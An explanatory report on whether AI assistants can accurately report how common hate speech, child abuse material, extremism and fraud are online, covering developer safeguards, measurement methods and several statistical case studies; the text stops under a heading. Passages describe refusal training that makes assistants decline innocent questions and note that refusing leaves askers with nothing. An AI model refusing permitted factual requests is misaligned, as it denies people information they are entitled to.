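# Should AI assistants report how common harmful content is when they were trained not to produce it?

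## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, including questions about harmful material on the internet. For example, someone might ask, "How much of what people see on Facebook is hate speech, and is it rising?" A useful reply would give a number, the period it covers, who measured it, and the trend. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020), written by a Facebook product manager, gave the company's first published figure, which was 10 to 11 views of hate speech in every 10,000 views between July and September 2020. An assistant could repeat that figure, add that it is years old, and look for a newer one without producing any hate speech.

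The same assistant has been trained to avoid writing hate speech, and its developer has probably also removed a lot of hateful text from its training data. These measures are meant to prevent hateful posts, but the user is asking for a statistic about hate speech. Because the request and its answer use some of the same words as hateful posts, the measures can also affect the assistant's answer, depending on how each one works.

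### Where a developer can act

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. During pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a figure of more than 10 trillion word fragments for this text. During post-training, before the public uses the model, developers adjust the weights again with smaller sets of examples and scored answers until the model behaves like an assistant.

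Developers filter data before training, removing or rewriting text and images so that the model never trains on the originals. For content that is illegal under EU law, OpenAI lists keyword rules, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. A model cannot recite a text it never trained on, though it may piece together something similar from text that passed the filter. It also cannot recall a statistic that appeared only on pages the filter removed. Developers can easily cause this second effect by accident, because whether a text is harmful depends on its context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this dependence on context among the reasons large datasets are hard to filter.

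Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a typical sequence for the company's chatbot, Grok. The developer first trains the model on worked examples in which it reasons about the refusal policy. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts many harmful and harmless requests, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The harmless requests matter because a model can learn to refuse too much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, expresses the trade-off as a total reward equal to α times a helpfulness score plus (1 − α) times a safety score, with α typically between 0.6 and 0.8. If the safety score has too much weight, the model starts to decline innocent requests, such as a student's question about violence in history.

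Refusal training alters a model's weights, but it mainly changes what the model tends to do with its abilities and has much less effect on the abilities themselves. Developers rely on this when they test for danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Testers ran that version through a simulated influence campaign to see how well it could manipulate people.

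A guardrail is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers while the assistant is in use and blocks whatever it classes as harmful, leaving the assistant's weights unchanged. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. The general public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted organisations can get Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement in November. A developer can also repair a guardrail without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised the written rules behind its biology classifier and retrained the classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless questions.

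*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, points out that similar classifiers can clean training data or screen live traffic, and that whatever a classifier misses in one use it will also miss in the other. False positives should carry over too. A classifier that mistakes news reports about hate speech for hate speech will remove them from the training data if it is used there, and will block questions about them if it is used as a guardrail.

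Developers commonly use all these measures together. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes filtering child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of training data and using classifiers to check text, images and audio in real time. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals with classifiers layered on top. The cause of a disappointing answer is hard to tell from outside because the user sees much the same thing in each case. If an assistant gives no figure for hate speech on Facebook, the figure may be missing from its training data, the model may have learned to avoid the subject, or a guardrail may have blocked the answer.

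### What the number counts

"How much" is ambiguous, and the published statistics answer it in at least three ways.

Prevalence is the share of posts or views that are harmful, or of people who are affected, in a stated period. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) calls a count of distinct posts the simplest measure and a count of views the more meaningful one, since some posts reach far more people than others. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence on the image-sharing site Pinterest as the day's total views of items that break a given rule, divided by the day's views of everything.

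The same harm can look rare or common depending on the total it is measured against, such as all views or all users. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) compares two figures on bullying. Facebook reported that 0.08 percent of views were of content that broke its bullying and harassment rules, while in surveys 11 percent of 13-to-15-year-olds reported being bullied within a seven-day period. Both figures can be correct, because a teenager sees many posts in a week and a single cruel one is enough for them to report being bullied.

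A report count is the number of complaints or notifications a body received. It depends on how much harm there is and on who reports it and how. An enforcement count is the number of items a platform removed or otherwise acted on, and it depends on how hard the platform looked. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which covers Facebook and Instagram, has separate headings for the prevalence of hateful conduct and the amount the company acted on.

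An invented platform shows how far the figures can drift apart.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Views of all posts | 10 million | 10 million |
| Views of hateful posts | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Prevalence (share of views) | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| User reports of hate speech | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Removals of hateful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose users wrote the same number of hateful posts in both months. In April, one of them went viral and got 5,000 extra views before anyone took it down, so prevalence rose by half. The platform had also moved its "report" button into a menu, and reports halved. Its detection software caught as many posts as before. Someone could therefore use an accurate statistic to say that hate speech had risen, fallen sharply or stayed the same.

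Real user reports are unreliable in similar ways. Kantor notes that people in places with low digital literacy may not know they can report a post, while others report posts about rival sports teams or spoilers for television shows. Dobi and colleagues add that some users leave harmful content unreported because they went looking for it. At Pinterest, prevalence and confirmed user reports correlate only weakly.

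An assistant answering the opening question therefore has to say what kind of count it is giving. If it presents a removal total as "the amount of hate speech on Facebook", it is wrong even if the figure is accurate.

### Talking about harm and doing harm

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Using harmful language means doing something with the words, such as insulting, recruiting or deceiving someone, while mentioning it means quoting or describing them. A woman who quotes a slur to object to it is mentioning it, and the paper studies software that cannot tell her post from the insult she is answering.

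The question about Facebook is further removed from the harm than her post is, because she has to repeat the slur to make her point, while reporting a prevalence figure only requires naming a category.

Knowledge, recognition and generation are also different abilities. Knowledge here means being able to state facts about harmful content, recognition means being able to identify an instance of it, and generation means being able to produce one.

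| | Knowledge | Recognition | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | Stating when a group published its manifesto | Telling a recruitment post from a news story about recruitment | Writing a recruitment post |
| Child abuse | Stating how many reports a hotline received last year | Flagging a chat in which an adult is grooming a child | Producing abuse material |
| Fraud | Stating how much money victims lost to investment scams | Spotting that an email from "the bank" is fake | Writing the fake email |

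People often have one of these abilities without the others. A bank clerk may recognise a scam call within seconds without knowing how many there were last year, and a criminologist may know the yearly totals but be unable to make a convincing scam call. The abilities may not be as easy to separate in a language model, which learns all of them from the same text.

### Why the kind of content matters

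CSAM, extremist propaganda and fraud scripts all appear on developers' lists of forbidden output, but for different reasons.

CSAM is illegal to possess in most countries, with narrow exceptions for bodies such as the police. So a developer cannot gather examples to train a filter or test what a model has learned, as it could with insults, and has to rely on specialist organisations. OpenAI, for example, uses a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection software, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images.

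With extremist text, by contrast, historians, journalists and police analysts hold and study it in bulk, and a textbook can quote a manifesto at length. Some legal limits apply. British law, for example, makes it an offence to hold material likely to be useful to a terrorist unless the holder has a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. But the danger of extremist text lies mostly in its power to persuade, which critical commentary around a quotation can reduce.

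A fraud script is dangerous because it works. Having a copy is generally lawful, and banks print sample scam messages to warn their customers. But a complete script serves as instructions, and a swindler can copy it from a warning as easily as from anywhere else. The distinction between use and mention therefore gives less protection for a fraud script than for a manifesto. It gives no protection for an abuse image, because showing the image to condemn it still shows the child.

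Statistics carry none of these dangers, and companies routinely publish them in press releases. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives all three kinds of count on one public web page: the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, an enforcement count of over 159 million scam advertisements removed in 2025, and more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation that the company sent to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the last quarter of that year. The available figures vary with the kind of content. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* gives child safety as an example of a severe problem that is too rare for its prevalence to be measured, so an answer about CSAM will often have to rely on report counts, despite their faults.

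### Three separate questions

Whether an assistant should report how common harmful content is turns on three things that need different evidence.

An assistant can report the figure only if someone has measured it and the measurement has reached the model. Every model has a training cut-off, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic gives June 2026 for Fable 5.1, so that model's assistant could report the contents of a platform report published that September only through retrieval, which means looking up documents while it answers. The cut-off matters most when a user asks whether the content is becoming more common, because a trend requires the latest figure as well as older ones. Data filtering can also keep the figure from the model if it removed the pages that contained it.

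Accuracy is how close an answer comes to the true figure or, if nobody knows it, to the best published estimate. If a platform measured 0.11 percent, an answer of 0.1 percent is accurate and an answer of 5 percent is not. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. A model is well calibrated at 80 percent confidence if about eighty of every hundred answers it gives at that level are right. A model without the exact figure can still be useful if it gives a range wide enough to reflect its uncertainty or states that it has no estimate, and either is better than a precise wrong number stated with confidence.

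Whether the assistant should answer at all is a question about conduct. Developers settle it partly in written rules, and testing the model's memory cannot settle it. If the assistant refuses, the parent, reporter or legislator who asked goes away with nothing or finds a worse source. If it answers, the figure might help someone who means harm. It is hard to see how the share of Facebook views that contain hate speech would do so. A finer breakdown, such as which platforms are slowest to remove recruitment videos, could be of some use to a recruiter, although regulators and researchers need it too.

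## How the amount of harmful content online is measured

Almost every published figure for harmful content comes from one of four methods, each of which leaves something out. Researchers read a random sample of posts, platforms sample what their users see, survey teams ask people what has happened to them, and hotlines, police forces and companies count the reports they receive.

| Method | What it counts | What it leaves out |
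|---|---|---|
| Random sample of posts | Harmful posts as a share of all posts | How many people saw each post, and anything outside the days and languages sampled |
| Platform sample of views | Rule-breaking views as a share of all views | Harmful posts that the platform's rules allow, and who the targets were |
| Survey of victims | People who say that something happened to them | Harm that victims do not know about or will not disclose |
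| Reports and complaints | Notifications that reached an organisation | Everything that nobody reported |

### Reading a random sample of posts

The most direct method is to draw posts at random, have people read them and count the harmful ones. Outsiders can rarely do this because it requires access to everything users posted. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used an archive of all 375 million public tweets posted on Twitter (now X) in a 24-hour period starting on 21 September 2022. They sampled 540,000 of these tweets across eight languages and four countries. For each language, they drew 30,000 tweets purely at random and another 15,000 with a method that favoured tweets with many early likes, replies and shares.

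Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet, using the definition of hateful conduct in Twitter's rules at the time. On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 0.025% were violent hate speech. That comes to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 202,000 to 250,000. The researchers estimate that someone reading a chronological feed would see a hateful tweet about once every two days.

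The 0.29% rate is easy to misapply to all 375 million tweets, which gives more than a million hateful tweets, nearly five times the researchers' total of 225,000. That total covers only original tweets in the eight languages, while the 375 million include retweets and tweets in every other language.

Harmful posts are also rare enough that even a big sample contains few of them. In a random sample of 30,000 tweets, a rate of 0.29% means 87 hateful ones. The 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number found. For 87 tweets that is about 21%, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.23% to 0.35%. Violent hate speech would turn up only seven or eight times in the same sample, with a margin of error of over 70%. One language's sample therefore couldn't show whether violent hate speech had risen by half.

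The definition of hate speech matters as much as the sample size. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day, used 240,000 hand-labelled tweets and found that 0.7% were hateful. That is more than twice the figure in the later study, although the two teams had several members in common. *HATEDAY* counted attacks on political groups as hate speech, and these made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample. Twitter's rules protected characteristics such as race, religion and gender, but not political affiliation. The two averages also cover different sets of tweets. The earlier one gives four countries the same weight as the eight languages, and among those countries the rate ran from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

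Annotators also disagree more than the usual statistic suggests. In the 2024 study, all three annotators chose the same label for 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are plainly harmless and easy to agree on. Tonneau and colleagues describe human agreement on whether a tweet is hateful or merely offensive as only moderate.

The study covers only one day, so it cannot show a trend. It would also be hard to repeat. The team chose the period before Twitter changed owners in late 2022 because outsiders could still get data on this scale, and they note that researchers' access to platform data has been shrinking since.

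### When software does the labelling

The 540,000 tweets needed 1.6 million human labels. A classifier can label that many tweets far more cheaply, so many published estimates rely on one. Tonneau and colleagues tested how well this works with widely used open-source classifiers, a commercial one called Perspective API, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which they asked to judge each tweet.

All of them did badly on precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful. Any setting that caught most of the hateful tweets also flagged many harmless ones, and GPT-5.1 caught a high share of hateful tweets only with very low precision. The main cause was swearing and abuse that didn't target anyone's race, religion or other protected characteristic. Such tweets made up 38% of the 0.5% that the best conventional classifiers scored as most hateful. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech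 without endorsing it.

Older test sets had made hate speech detectors look better than they are on ordinary tweets. Average precision summarises a model's performance over all possible settings. The models in the 2024 study scored 87.2% on a set of short sentences written to test such detectors, 40% on existing academic collections of hate speech, and 9.4% on the random tweets. Academic collections contain a far higher proportion of hate than a normal day on Twitter does, so a classifier has fewer harmless posts to get wrong.

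GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But even a very good classifier has trouble with rare content. For example, a classifier might flag 90% of hateful tweets (its sensitivity) and leave 99% of harmless tweets unflagged (its specificity). The results below are for 100,000 tweets, with hateful tweets at the rate found on Twitter.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
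|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 261 | 29 | 290 |
| Harmless | 997 | 98,713 | 99,710 |
| All tweets | 1,258 | 98,742 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 1.26% of tweets, but only about a fifth of those are hateful. Someone who published 1.26% as the prevalence of hate speech would report more than four times the true share, even though the classifier sounds excellent.

Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, and they have a correction for it. The flagged share has two parts, the hateful tweets that the classifier catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

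flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the calculation is (0.01258 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00258 / 0.89, which gives the correct 0.29%.

This correction is reliable only if the analyst knows the specificity almost exactly. Suppose the analyst assumes 99%, but the true figure is 98.9%. The classifier then flags 1.36% of the tweets, and the correction gives 0.40%, although the true share is still 0.29%. If specificity fell by that much between two years, perhaps because people had started swearing more, the corrected series would show hate speech rising by almost 40% even though the true share had not changed.

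Measuring the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence, would require hand-labelling about 38,000 harmless tweets. Anyone who hand-labelled that many random tweets could count the hateful ones directly and would not need the correction.

A safer way to use a classifier is to choose which posts people label based on its scores. Tonneau and colleagues found that half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so labellers who concentrate on those find far more hateful tweets per hour. Dobi and colleagues use a version of this approach at Pinterest. They give items with some features a higher chance of being sampled, then correct for the unequal chances in the calculation.

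Suppose a platform has a million views in a day, and a classifier puts 10,000 of them in a high-risk pile and 990,000 in a low-risk pile. Labellers check a random 1,000 views from each. They find 200 violations in the high-risk sample, which scales up to 2,000 in the whole pile, and one in the low-risk sample, which scales up to 990. The estimate is 2,990 violating views, or about 0.3%. A poor classifier would make the estimate less precise, but not systematically too high or too low, because every view had a known chance of selection.

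However, the Pinterest team also uses a large language model to do the labelling, so labelling errors still matter. In the example, a labeller with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about ten of the 1,000 low-risk views. Those ten would represent 9,900 views and more than quadruple the estimate. A team that labels with a model therefore has to keep checking it against items that people have labelled carefully.

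### Sampling what users see

Platforms have access that outside researchers lack, and the largest platforms prefer to sample views. Facebook (2019) compared this method to measuring air quality, which regulators judge by the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. The company samples content views and counts how many showed something that broke its rules, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one.

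The measure captures harm that removal counts miss. It counts views of a rule-breaking post whether nobody detected the post, moderators reached it too late, or a moderator reviewed it and wrongly left it up. It excludes posts that the company removed before anyone saw them.

By this measure, Facebook (2021) put hate speech at 0.05% of views, about half the 0.10% to 0.11% that Kantor had reported a year earlier. The company published the figure while defending itself against press coverage of leaked internal documents. According to Tonneau and colleagues, those documents indicated that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content. The two figures are compatible because the first is hate speech as a share of everything users saw, while the second is the share of hateful content that Facebook took down. A platform can leave most hateful posts up and still have a low prevalence if few people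 see them.

The company, now called Meta, has published newer figures for the first half of 2026. Meta reports that prevalence stayed level in most areas, and it lists these changes:

| | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
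| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

Meta describes the rise in violent content on Facebook and Instagram as "0.05%". It means 0.05 percentage points, which is an increase of about a third on Facebook and a half on Instagram. An assistant that repeated "rose by 0.05%" would make a large change seem negligible. Meta's summary gives no number for hateful conduct, so a user is still likely to hear the 2021 figure, five years later.

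Meta may also have produced the new figures differently from the old ones. In March 2026 it announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that this would show in its next reports, which covered the first half of 2026. In its summary of those figures, Meta credits language models with finding more nudity to remove, but it does not mention whether a model also labelled the sample. If one did, some of the fall in nudity could come from the change in labelling, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

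The concern is realistic because changes in labelling have moved Meta's figures several times, even when people did the labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook to better training for labellers. Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025, as quoted by Social Media Today, attributes increases in nudity, violent content and bullying largely to new training and review procedures. In the following quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta said that it only "appeared to increase" because reviewers had changed how they labelled the sample.

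Each of those changes breaks the series, since the numbers before and after it measure slightly different things. Meta could make them comparable by having the old and new labellers judge the same sample and publishing both results. Without that, a trend line from 2020 to 2026 would mix real changes in what users saw with changes in how labellers judged it.

### Why Meta and its critics disagree about 2025

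In January 2025 Meta stopped using professional fact-checkers in the United States and relaxed its rules on speech about topics such as gender and sexual identity. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation, then studied nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, 50 from each main party. It compared the six months before the changes with the six months after. Social Media Today reported the counts.

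| Comments aimed at the 100 lawmakers | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

Hateful comments and threats both rose about fourfold. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesman's reply that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025." Both statements can be true.

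The main reason is that Meta divides by all the views on its platform. The study found 23,100 more hateful comments in the second period than in the first. If 10,000 people saw each extra comment, which is a high estimate, those comments would account for 231 million views. If two billion people each see 50 items on Facebook a day, the total over six months is about 18 trillion views. The extra comments would then add roughly 0.001 percentage points to prevalence, and Meta publishes its figures to the nearest 0.01, so abuse of politicians could quadruple, or even grow tenfold, without showing up.

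Meta also counts only what its rules forbid. When it relaxed the rules, some posts no longer counted as violations, which lowers measured prevalence even if users see the same posts. A comparison within 2025 also starts in January, the month of the policy change. If hateful conduct jumped that month and then stayed level, it would be accurate to say that it did not increase throughout the year.

The Center's figures are also limited because they count hateful comments, and the news reports do not give the total number of comments in each period. If the eight million comments were split evenly between the two periods, the hateful share rose from about 0.17% to 0.75%, roughly a fourfold increase. If the lawmakers received twice as many comments in the second period, which included the start of a new presidency, the share rose from about 0.26% to 0.56%, roughly double.

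The study also relied on AI labels. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the researchers used systems based on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, checked the results by hand and found an accuracy of about 79%. This figure cannot be the specificity, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 21% of harmless comments would have flagged well over a million of them, and the counts in the table add up to about 100,000. The 79% may be the share of flagged comments that human checkers confirmed. If so, and if that share was the same in both periods, the true counts are about a fifth lower and the rise is still fourfold. The rise would be smaller if the share of false alarms grew. That might have happened if there was a surge of ordinary political insults, which classifiers tend to mislabel as hate.

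Other evidence suggests that something did change. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, counted antisemitic comments aimed at Jewish members of Congress on Facebook. The Jerusalem Post reports that the average rose from 6.5 a day before 4 February 2025 to nearly 30 a day, and stayed there until the count ended in April. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta's own first report after the policy change also showed more bullying and harassment, while the company was removing less content overall.

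The Center's study is therefore fair evidence that lawmakers faced more abuse, but weak evidence about what an ordinary Facebook user saw. Meta's figure is useful for that, but it is almost no use for judging the comments under a legislator's posts. An assistant asked whether hate on Facebook rose in 2025 would need to give both results and say whom each describes.

### Asking people what happened to them

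Sampling posts works poorly for measuring the sexual abuse of children online. Much of the abuse happens in private messages, and most researchers cannot legally hold the images. Researchers instead survey children about their experiences, or adults about their childhoods. These surveys estimate the share of people who have been abused this way, which cannot be converted into a share of posts or views.

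The widest collection of such surveys is an index from Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh. Its latest edition, *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), combines 147 studies from 60 countries, all with samples meant to represent the general population. It estimates that 6.7% of children experienced online solicitation in the past year (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 7.8%) and that 26.6% of people experience it at least once before the age of 18 (18.9% to 36.1%).

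The two figures differ by a factor of four because the questions cover different stretches of time, called recall periods. An assistant that says "about 27% of children face online solicitation" without adding "at some point before they turn 18" may lead the user to think that more than a quarter of children face it every year.

"Solicitation" is also a broad category. It includes an adult grooming a child over months, a single unwanted sexual message from a classmate and, in some surveys, messages sent to many people at once. Most of the surveys did not ask who the sender was. Stevenson and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about whether all of this should count as abuse. A narrower definition would give a lower number from the same children's experiences.

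Changes in method have had an even larger effect. Childlight (2024) estimated that 12.5% of children had experienced online solicitation in the past year. Its 2026 figure is barely half that. Stevenson and colleagues say the drop comes from a new method of analysis and does not mean that children became safer.

The new method deals with estimates for the past year and for the whole of childhood that can contradict each other. Some surveys ask only about one period and some only about the other, so the two estimates come from different groups of studies. In North America, the unadjusted rate of solicitation was 7.6% for the past year and 6.6% for all of childhood. That would be impossible in a single group of people, because anyone who experienced solicitation in the past year also experienced it during childhood.

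In *2026 Into the Light Index on Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*, the technical note to the index, Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues (2026) describe how they estimated the missing figures. They calculated the average ratio between the two answers in the twelve studies that had asked about both periods, then applied it to every other study, which had a large effect.

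| Online solicitation | Past year, before adjustment | Past year, after | Childhood, before adjustment | Childhood, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 13.5% | 7.4% | 19.6% | 37.4% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 12.3% | 6.8% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| North America | 7.6% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 12.9% |

The past-year estimates fell by almost half and the childhood estimates nearly doubled. These estimates are based on twelve studies and on the assumption that one ratio fits every country and age group. That assumption may not hold, for example, where most children got phones only recently, because adults there would report little online abuse in childhood while today's children report a lot. The technical note lists this assumption as a limitation.

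Comparisons between years can also mislead when the categories change. The 2024 estimate included 12.6% for image abuse, a category that combined taking or sharing sexual images without consent with exposing children to sexual content. The 2026 edition splits this category, with 1.6% for taking and sharing and 7.3% for unwanted exposure. Comparing 12.6% with 1.6% would wrongly suggest that image abuse had fallen by almost 90% in two years.

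Old figures also continue to be cited. In its announcement of the new index, Childlight (2026) repeated its earlier estimate that over 300 million children experience some form of online sexual abuse in a year. The new edition does not update that total, because the researchers found no new surveys that measured overall abuse. For solicitation alone, the 2024 estimate of 12.5% corresponded to 300 million children. At 6.7%, the same calculation gives about 160 million. A model trained on both sets of documents will have been exposed to both numbers, with little indication that they were produced by different methods.

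No adjustment can fill the gaps in the surveys. Childlight found no surveys on solicitation in the Middle East and North Africa. A child whose photograph circulates without their knowledge cannot report it. None of the nationally representative surveys had yet included questions about abuse that involved AI. The studies date from 2006 to 2024, so even the "past year" estimate averages over nearly two decades and cannot show whether the problem is growing.

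### Counting reports and removals

Counts of reports are the quickest figures to produce, and for child abuse images they are often the only ones. Meta sent 2.6 million reports to the US clearinghouse in the last quarter of 2025. It says that over 2 million concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared, and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children. Many people can share the same video, so the number of reports does not show how many children, or even how many images, are involved.

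Report counts also rise when organisations look harder. A company that improves its scanning, or begins to scan data it has gathered for training AI, will send more reports even if no more abuse is happening. Encryption lowers the counts, because a company cannot report what it can no longer see. Stevenson and colleagues warn that a fall in detected abuse images may therefore be bad news and a rise may be good news. In one source they studied, analysts in several countries tagged 40% to 65% more images as "self-generated" in 2024 than in 2023. The tag means that the child held the camera, often under pressure from someone else. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that analysts are getting better at recognising such images.

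Adding different organisations' totals together makes the count less accurate because it can include the same reports twice. For example, the Internet Watch Foundation publishes its own figures, and INHOPE, an international network of 57 hotlines that includes the Foundation, also counts the Foundation's reports in its totals.

Fraud statistics also come from both complaints and surveys. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, count the complaints they receive. The Crime Survey for England and Wales instead asks a sample of the population whether anyone has defrauded them, so it includes victims who never told the authorities. Some were too embarrassed to report the fraud, and others saw no point because their bank had refunded them.

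As with user reports on a platform, the number of complaints depends on how easy it is to complain. If a government launched a simple reporting app, complaints could rise while fraud fell. A good survey would detect the fall, but it would miss people who never realised they had been cheated. It also would not show how many scam messages were online, since most fool nobody. Complaints are still useful for spotting a new kind of scam quickly and for adding up the losses victims declare.

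Removal counts measure scams directly, but only those that the platform found. Meta says that it removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The other 8%, nearly 13 million advertisements, were removed only after users reported them. Because these figures leave out scam advertisements that Meta never removed, they do not show that the company caught 92% of all scam advertisements.

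How much a platform removes depends heavily on which rules it chooses to enforce. When Tonneau and colleagues rechecked their sample of tweets after five months, only about 20% of the hateful ones were gone. After they controlled for other differences between tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than ordinary tweets, but the difference for hate speech was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet Twitter's last transparency report before its sale presented hate speech as one of the categories it had acted on most often. Anyone using removals to estimate the amount of hate speech would have been measuring mostly Twitter's priorities.

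Platforms also remove some content by mistake. Meta now publishes its "enforcement precision", which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content it acted on that broke the rules. The average was around 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven was wrong. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts in a quarter. Both can be right, because the first error rate is a share of the content Meta acted on and the second is a share of all posts.

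### The thin evidence on terrorist content

Measurements of extremist content are the least reliable. Researchers and platforms can sample hate speech because it is fairly common, but terrorist propaganda is much rarer. Suppose it accounts for one view in a million, which would be 100,000 views a day on a platform with 100 billion daily views. A sample of 30,000 views would have only a 3% chance of containing any. If the labellers found none, they could conclude only that the true rate was probably below 0.01%, because the 95% upper limit after finding nothing is about 3 divided by the sample size. That limit is a hundred times the true rate, so a tenfold increase in propaganda could go unnoticed.

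Surveys don't reliably measure how many people have seen extremist material. A person drawn in by a recruitment video may not think of it as extremist, and someone upset by a news report about an attack may say they have seen terrorist content.

Most of the remaining data are counts of enforcement. Social Media Today reports that in the second quarter of 2025 Meta acted on less content under its "Dangerous Organizations" heading, which covers terrorism and organised hate. Meta had already decided to enforce several of its rules less strictly, so the fall is weak evidence that groups were posting less. In March 2026 Meta announced a new definition of groups that incite violence and moved its enforcement against conspiracy networks linked to violence to a different policy, so some removals may now appear under another heading.

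Official figures have a similar limit. EU law lets national authorities order a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour, but a count of those orders measures only how often officials used the power. It leaves out content that platforms removed on their own and content that nobody found. If a user asks how much terrorist propaganda is online and whether it is increasing, an assistant can report what one company removed or how many orders officials issued. It has no good estimate of the total, and any precise percentage it gives is probably made up.

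## How a training-data filter distorted a child abuse statistic

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. Much of its evidence came from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse to which US technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), The Star's reprint of the article, NCMEC received 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports and OpenAI sent 75,000.

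Amazon's reports came from a filter it ran on its training data. None of them concerned AI-generated images, and almost everything the filter flagged turned out not to be abuse material.

### How the misreading spread

Other outlets repeated the figure within days. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025) also described all 485,000 reports as AI-generated CSAM. The New York Times added a correction to its article the next day. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the correction said the total covered attempts to create material as well as finished material. Amazon's reports involved neither. The press release for a US Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

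NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025), published in September, counted 440,419 reports "related to" generative AI in the same six months, up from 6,835 a year earlier. "Related to" was more careful than the newspaper's wording, but the post did not break the total down or mention Amazon. The total also did not fit the July figures, since Amazon's and OpenAI's reports alone had come to 455,000.

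A warning sign appeared in the original article, where John Shehan, a senior NCMEC official, told the newspaper that the companies filing the most reports are typically the ones that look hardest.

### What Amazon was reporting

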